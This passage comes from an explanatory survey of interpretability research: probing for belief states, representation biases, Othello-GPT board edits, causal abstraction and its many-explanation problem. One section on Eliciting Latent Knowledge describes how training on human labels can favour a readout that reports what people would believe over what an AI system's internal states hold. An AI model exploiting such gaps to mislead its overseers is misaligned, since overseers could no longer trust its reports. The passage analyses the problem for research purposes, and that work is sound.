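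The network therefore kept distinctions that it didn't need to predict the next bit. A good fit shows that the activations keep the 36 beliefs apart, but it is weaker evidence about the distances between them. The combined layers have more activations than there are beliefs, so a linear map can generally put these points anywhere. A stricter control would give every history with one belief the position of another belief, and check that the fit gets worse.

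### Beliefs in large language models

Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for the same geometry in six general-purpose language models, without further training. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden process, such as a string of Fs, Qs and Vs, and the models' predictions improved as they read more. They did this for 40 processes, 30 of which they designed, so the models were unlikely to have seen them. Linear probes at the best layer recovered the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs failed almost completely.

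In two of the four families of processes, the activations revealed more about the beliefs than the true next-letter probabilities would. This was impossible in Mess3, where the beliefs and those probabilities are equivalent. The advantage was generally larger in the processes where the theory predicts a larger one, and that pattern is harder to explain away than a single high score.

Other controls were less reassuring. Balcells and colleagues generated sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before, then measured how well the models' activations predicted the beliefs that the full process would imply. The scores were surprisingly high in three of the four families. Probes also fitted the beliefs of a related but wrong process better than they would have if the activations held only the correct beliefs. So some of the R² reflects general information about recent letters, which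 a flexible probe can use to fit many different beliefs. The study also chose processes that the models could predict well, and it can't show that models form such beliefs about ordinary text, where nobody can calculate the correct belief for comparison.

### Features that are easy to miss

The researchers in all these studies knew what to look for. Without that knowledge, researchers can miss a feature that a network uses. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to report two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other a complicated one. The network learned both perfectly and used both in the same way, to make a yes-or-no decision about each. Yet in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in activations and the complicated one for only about 5%. A plot of the main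 directions of variation would show clear clusters for the simple feature and no sign of the other.

This is partly because networks learn simple features first. Complicated features can also be computed in several ways, which spreads their effect over more directions. The bias also affects comparisons between networks. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the simple feature, and very different from one trained only on the complicated feature. Separately trained models may therefore look alike partly because they have all learned the same simple features.

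Lampinen and colleagues compare this to the *streetlight effect*, named after the story of a man who looks for his keys where the light is best. A probe trained to detect the complicated feature could have found it, but the researcher would first have to suspect it was there.

A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing, because a network could in principle hold it in a form that no simple probe can read. *Homomorphic encryption*, for example, allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A toy version adds a secret 7 to each digit and keeps only the last digit of the result, so 2 becomes 9 and 5 becomes 2. Adding 9 and 2 gives 11, which becomes 1. Someone who knows the secret subtracts 7 twice, wrapping around from 0 to 9, and gets 7, the sum of 2 and 5. Real schemes can carry out any calculation on encrypted numbers, and their intermediate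 steps look meaningless without the key. Lampinen and colleagues note that such schemes are too slow for many uses, which may be one reason why trained networks tend towards simpler formats.

If each neuron had one recognisable function, reading single neurons could reduce the need to guess in advance what to look for. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama-2 that tracked where places are or when events happened. But they found them by searching for neurons whose weights resembled a probe they had already trained, so they too knew what to look for, and they expected most features to be spread over many neurons. In the network that Lampinen and colleagues describe, even neurons that carried information about the complicated feature mostly varied with the simple one, so labelling a neuron by the feature it varies with most may miss another that affects it less but matters just as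 much.

### When people supply the labels

A probe can also learn to report the wrong thing. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), an Alignment Research Center report. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's internal states might distinguish the theft from an ordinary day, even though the video looks the same. The problem is how to train a readout that reports whether the diamond is really there.

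The obvious method is to have people watch videos, label whether the diamond is there, and fit the readout to their labels. Two readouts would fit. One reports whether the diamond is there according to the system's internal states, and the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If the labels are always right, both get a perfect score, and more examples of the same kind can't distinguish them. If the video misleads people in ten cases out of a thousand and the system detects every theft, the first readout scores 99% on the human labels and the second scores 100%, so training favours the wrong readout.

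Limiting the readout to simple functions might help if translating the system's internal description of the vault were simpler than predicting what a person would say. But that description could be so unlike ours that translating it is harder. Language models also learn from what people write, so information about what people believe is probably easy to read from their activations. Barenholtz cites earlier studies in which probes for whether a statement is true failed to generalise in basic ways, although such failures can have other causes.

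Experiments with known processes avoid this problem because researchers calculate the correct belief for every history. They can also look up a city's latitude. The risk is greatest for facts that people can't check, where a readout would be most useful.

### State distinctions, distances and uncertainty

Probes give their strongest evidence about which states a network distinguishes. If a linear probe can separate two states on new inputs using the trained network's activations, but not using the raw input or an untrained network's activations, then training has made the difference easy to read. The 36 beliefs show that training can do this even for differences that don't affect the next prediction. A failed probe is much weaker evidence that a distinction is missing, because the same beliefs were hard to read from any single layer.

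The evidence on **distances and ordering** is weaker, because a linear probe can stretch some directions and ignore others, so two cities that it puts side by side may be far apart in the activations. Language models clearly order places and dates on a coarse scale, but they order them poorly within countries and centuries. In small networks, belief geometry gives better support for particular distances, especially where the predicted shape appears without fitting a map to it. Some correspondence is also to be expected because, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains, histories that lead to nearby beliefs must lead to similar predictions. But similar predictions need not imply similar real causes, because very different causes can have almost the same observable effects.

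Belief geometry is good evidence that networks can track how likely each hidden state is, at least for small processes with known rules. But these are the states of the simplest model that generates the data, and infinitely many other models generate the same data. The simplest model of the machine that picks one of two bent coins every morning has a single state, so a perfect predictor needs no belief about which coin is in the machine, and a probe may find none.

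## Changing internal states to test what a network uses

A probe can recover a quantity that the network doesn't use, and the usual controls don't rule this out. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that with enough activations, some linear map may well recover a simple fact about the world that no later layer uses.

To test whether a network uses a quantity it encodes, researchers run it on an ordinary input, change the activations that encode the quantity partway through, and let the remaining layers finish. If the network uses the quantity, its output should change to fit the new value. One team found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a model of Amazon reviews, then fixed its activation while the model wrote. The model wrote negative text when the activation was zero and positive text when it was one. If an edit doesn't change the output, the result is harder to interpret, because the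 network may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves in Othello from a list of earlier moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million random games without giving it the rules or the layout of the board. The move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games can't alone explain this accuracy, since another version, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02%.

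Probes with a hidden layer misread 1.7% of squares at the trained network's best layer, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. To test whether the network used this representation of the board, the researchers picked a square and adjusted the activations until the probe reported a disc of the other colour there. In one example, the next layer restored the disc's true colour, so they repeated the edit at every layer from the middle of the network to the end.

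The researchers then counted the legal moves on the edited board, took the same number of the network's top-rated moves, and compared the two lists. They counted an error for each illegal move on the network's list and for each legal move missing from it. Because the lists were the same length, every wrong choice produced two errors. On boards that can arise in play, the edit cut the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12, or about six wrong moves per hundred boards.

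This is strong evidence because the researchers adjusted the activations to change the probe's reading, not to produce particular moves. Only their choice of starting layer favoured moves that matched the edited board. The edit worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have learned them from examples.

Linear probes had misclassified at least 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes made these errors because they were trained to read the wrong quantity. Othello-GPT encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), not whether it is black or white. Suppose an activation is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then gives 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no fixed threshold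 on that activation separates black from white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

With this code, the researchers could edit the board by adding a fixed vector at each layer. The first two rows of the table come from Li, Hopkins and colleagues, and the others come from Nanda and colleagues.

| Change to the encoded board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
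|---|---|---|
| A disc changes colour, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| A disc changes colour, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| A disc changes owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| A disc disappears | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edits in the second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| A disc loses its "just captured" mark | 1.69 | 0.49 |

### Many local rules

A network can use its internal board without working out every move from it. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of games, the right moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. As the game board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. Yet editing the internal board still changed the moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network combines several mechanisms for choosing moves.

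Researchers who traced individual neurons think Othello-GPT also works out the state of the board by adding up many narrow rules. It has only eight layers, so it can't update the board after each of up to 60 moves, as a person would. One neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". It does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

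Hundreds of other neurons detect patterns that make one particular move legal. When the researchers switched off such neurons in the middle layers, the probability of that move fell by only about 1.5 percentage points on average, which suggests that many neurons contribute to predicting the same move. The researchers could not rule out a single general algorithm that runs alongside these rules. But *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, published in 2023, reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello network, which can do very little step-by-step updating.

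More recent studies disagree about how much such boards matter. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2. They could match the models' internal states to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and the models had learned similar features. They consider these results much stronger evidence for the hypothesis than earlier work provided. The results show that the encoding isn't limited to one model design, but neither a good match nor similarity between models shows that the models use the board.

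Balogh and Jelasity inferred, more negatively, that the decoded board has no causal role in most of their chess networks. Training the networks to report the board as well as predict moves hardly reduced their illegal moves. Against the opponent that tried to mislead the probe, the network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 54% of games, less often than against the opponent that moved at random. In the last layer, the changes to the activations that would most improve the probe's reading were almost at right angles to those that would most improve the predicted move. But a network may use the board in its middle layers and no longer need it in the last one. The Othello edits began in the middle layers, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

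### Swapping one step of a calculation

The Othello edits test whether a network uses one quantity. Researchers can also test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, with inputs, intermediate variables and an output, by using *causal abstraction*, a framework Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern set out in 2019. The algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network if some map translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables, and if changing the network's states has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

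Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it adds the first two and then the third. The researcher runs it on (4, 5, 6) and records the activations that supposedly hold the partial sum, 9. The researcher then runs it on (1, 2, 3), which normally gives 6, but replaces the same activations with the recorded ones. If they hold the partial sum and the network uses it, the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. If the network doesn't use them, the output stays at 6. If they hold only the first number, the output becomes 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

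The output would also be 12 if the activations held the sum of the *last* two numbers, because the swap would carry over 5 + 6 = 11, and 1 + 11 = 12. Recording from (4, 6, 10) would distinguish the two possibilities. The output should be 10 + 3 = 13 if the activations hold the sum of the first two numbers, and 1 + 16 = 17 if they hold the sum of the last two. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's, a score called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

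The partial sum may also be spread over many neurons. In distributed alignment search, researchers train an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Training adjusts the map until the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. A high score is therefore less surprising than the success of the Othello edits, because the Othello researchers had fitted their probe to the board, not to the effects of the edits.

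### Too many explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such criteria pick out a single explanation in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could separately detect the case where only the first input is 1 and the case where only the second is.

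The researchers tried two candidate algorithms on this network. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to its neurons that passed every swap, and these perfect matches included some for each algorithm. They also started from the network instead, deleting parts of it and keeping whatever still computed XOR. This left 85 working subnetworks, and the neurons in each could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700.

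Some of these explanations could be true together. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network might compute the same thing twice. XOR is also an easy test to pass, because it has only four inputs (apart from a little added noise) and two outputs. These points don't explain why two different algorithms both passed. The problem also occurred in a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, where 3,209 subnetworks of the last few layers worked equally well. It became less severe when one small network had to compute several functions at once.

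A more general problem is that, with a complicated enough alignment map, the network that adds three numbers could pass even if it never computed a partial sum. Different inputs will usually produce different activations, so the map could amount to a table of every possible pair of runs. For (4, 5, 6) swapped into (1, 2, 3), the table would supply activations that make the network output 12.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible map can be used to match a network's activations to an algorithm's steps, every algorithm that solves a task matches every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer gives two inputs the same activations, that every output is reachable from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps. Newman's objection to purely structural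 knowledge also depends on allowing any match.

They also trained such maps on language models with up to 410 million parameters. In the task, two people such as Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names recur in the same order or in reverse. With flexible maps, every swap gave the result the algorithm predicted, even in models with random weights. Those models could not do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the maps.

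### Attempts to narrow the choice

The most common reply is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, a flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage of the largest model's training. Linear maps' scores rose roughly as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end of training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. A linear map fitted in one context may still fail in another. According to *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), the direction that encodes a concept seldom stays exactly the same across contexts in real networks.

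Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. It is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman". A second neuron is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and the model writes "are" when it is positive and "is" when it is negative. During a run on "man", a researcher replaces the two neurons' activity with their activity from a run on "woman", but only along the diagonal direction, which weights both neurons equally.

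The neurons add up to −4 for "man" and 2 for "woman". The swap makes up this difference of 6 by raising each neuron by 3, so the second neuron goes from −1 to 2 and the model writes "are". Gender now seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, and they found real examples in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. In the invented case, we can spot the mistake from the model's ordinary behaviour, because it writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". That check doesn't help when the true and false algorithms give the same answers on all ordinary inputs.

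Simplicity doesn't settle which explanation to choose either. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the smallest subnetwork still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a quite different one. They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to change the network's output, but two equally useful explanations could disagree about whether the network's model of the world is accurate.

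Tests on new inputs rule out more, provided the inputs differ enough from those used to fit the map. The flexible maps passed on new sentences that reused familiar names, but scored low when Sutter, Minder and colleagues tested them on sentences with entirely new names. This kind of test exposes a map that works like a lookup table, but a parasite feature could still pass if both of its directions behave the same way on the new inputs.

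An explanation can also be tested by the mistakes it predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explanations of networks should be falsifiable, and that how well an explanation fits a network is a well-defined question. The Othello rule about A4 suggests one such test. The rule ignores who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it should mislead the network when one of them is "mine". In those cases, the network took longer to settle on the right board, a delay that a table fitted to correct outputs gives no reason to expect.

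*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that a network can be aligned with an algorithm in many ways, and instead compares networks with each other through simplified descriptions of their layers. This method could show that two networks work in equivalent ways without identifying one correct account of how either works.

### Rules, dependence and separate parts

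Interventions are best at showing what depends on what inside a network. If researchers change the network's encoding of a disc on the Othello board and its predicted moves change to match, those predictions depend on that encoding. But the test doesn't show what depends on what in the world. If a network predicted children's aggression from whether they play violent games, editing its internal record of playing would change its prediction whichever of the three causal models was true. Researchers can tell that the dependence inside the Othello network matches the one in the game only because they already know that the board determines the legal moves.

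The evidence about transition rules is much weaker. Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the network's internal board only at the latest move and checked which moves it treated as legal next. This tests how the network uses the present state, not how it gets from one board to the next. The edit that removed a "just captured" mark comes closer to testing that, but it left more errors than the other edits. Othello-GPT may not have a general update rule, since it works out each board from the whole list of moves. Based on the failures after unfamiliar openings, Balogh and Jelasity conclude that even their chess networks trained on Lichess games had not captured the true transition rules.

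Claims that a network has separate parts for separate variables have the least support. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, this does not show where in the network each variable is. Locating the variables also requires assuming that each has its own group of neurons or directions. Méloux and colleagues found many such groupings in one tiny network. A claim about separate parts is more credible if the grouping, once fixed, predicts the effects of edits that researchers did not use to find it.

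Researchers have tested only small pieces of large models in this way. Exhaustive searches like the one by Méloux and colleagues are impossible in large networks. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers studying Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, tried only a few algorithms that they had written by hand. The experiment with Juana and Kristi concerned a single variable in a narrow task, whereas the Othello edits could change almost any square of a complete board. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will ever find a world model inside ChatGPT that completely determines its output.
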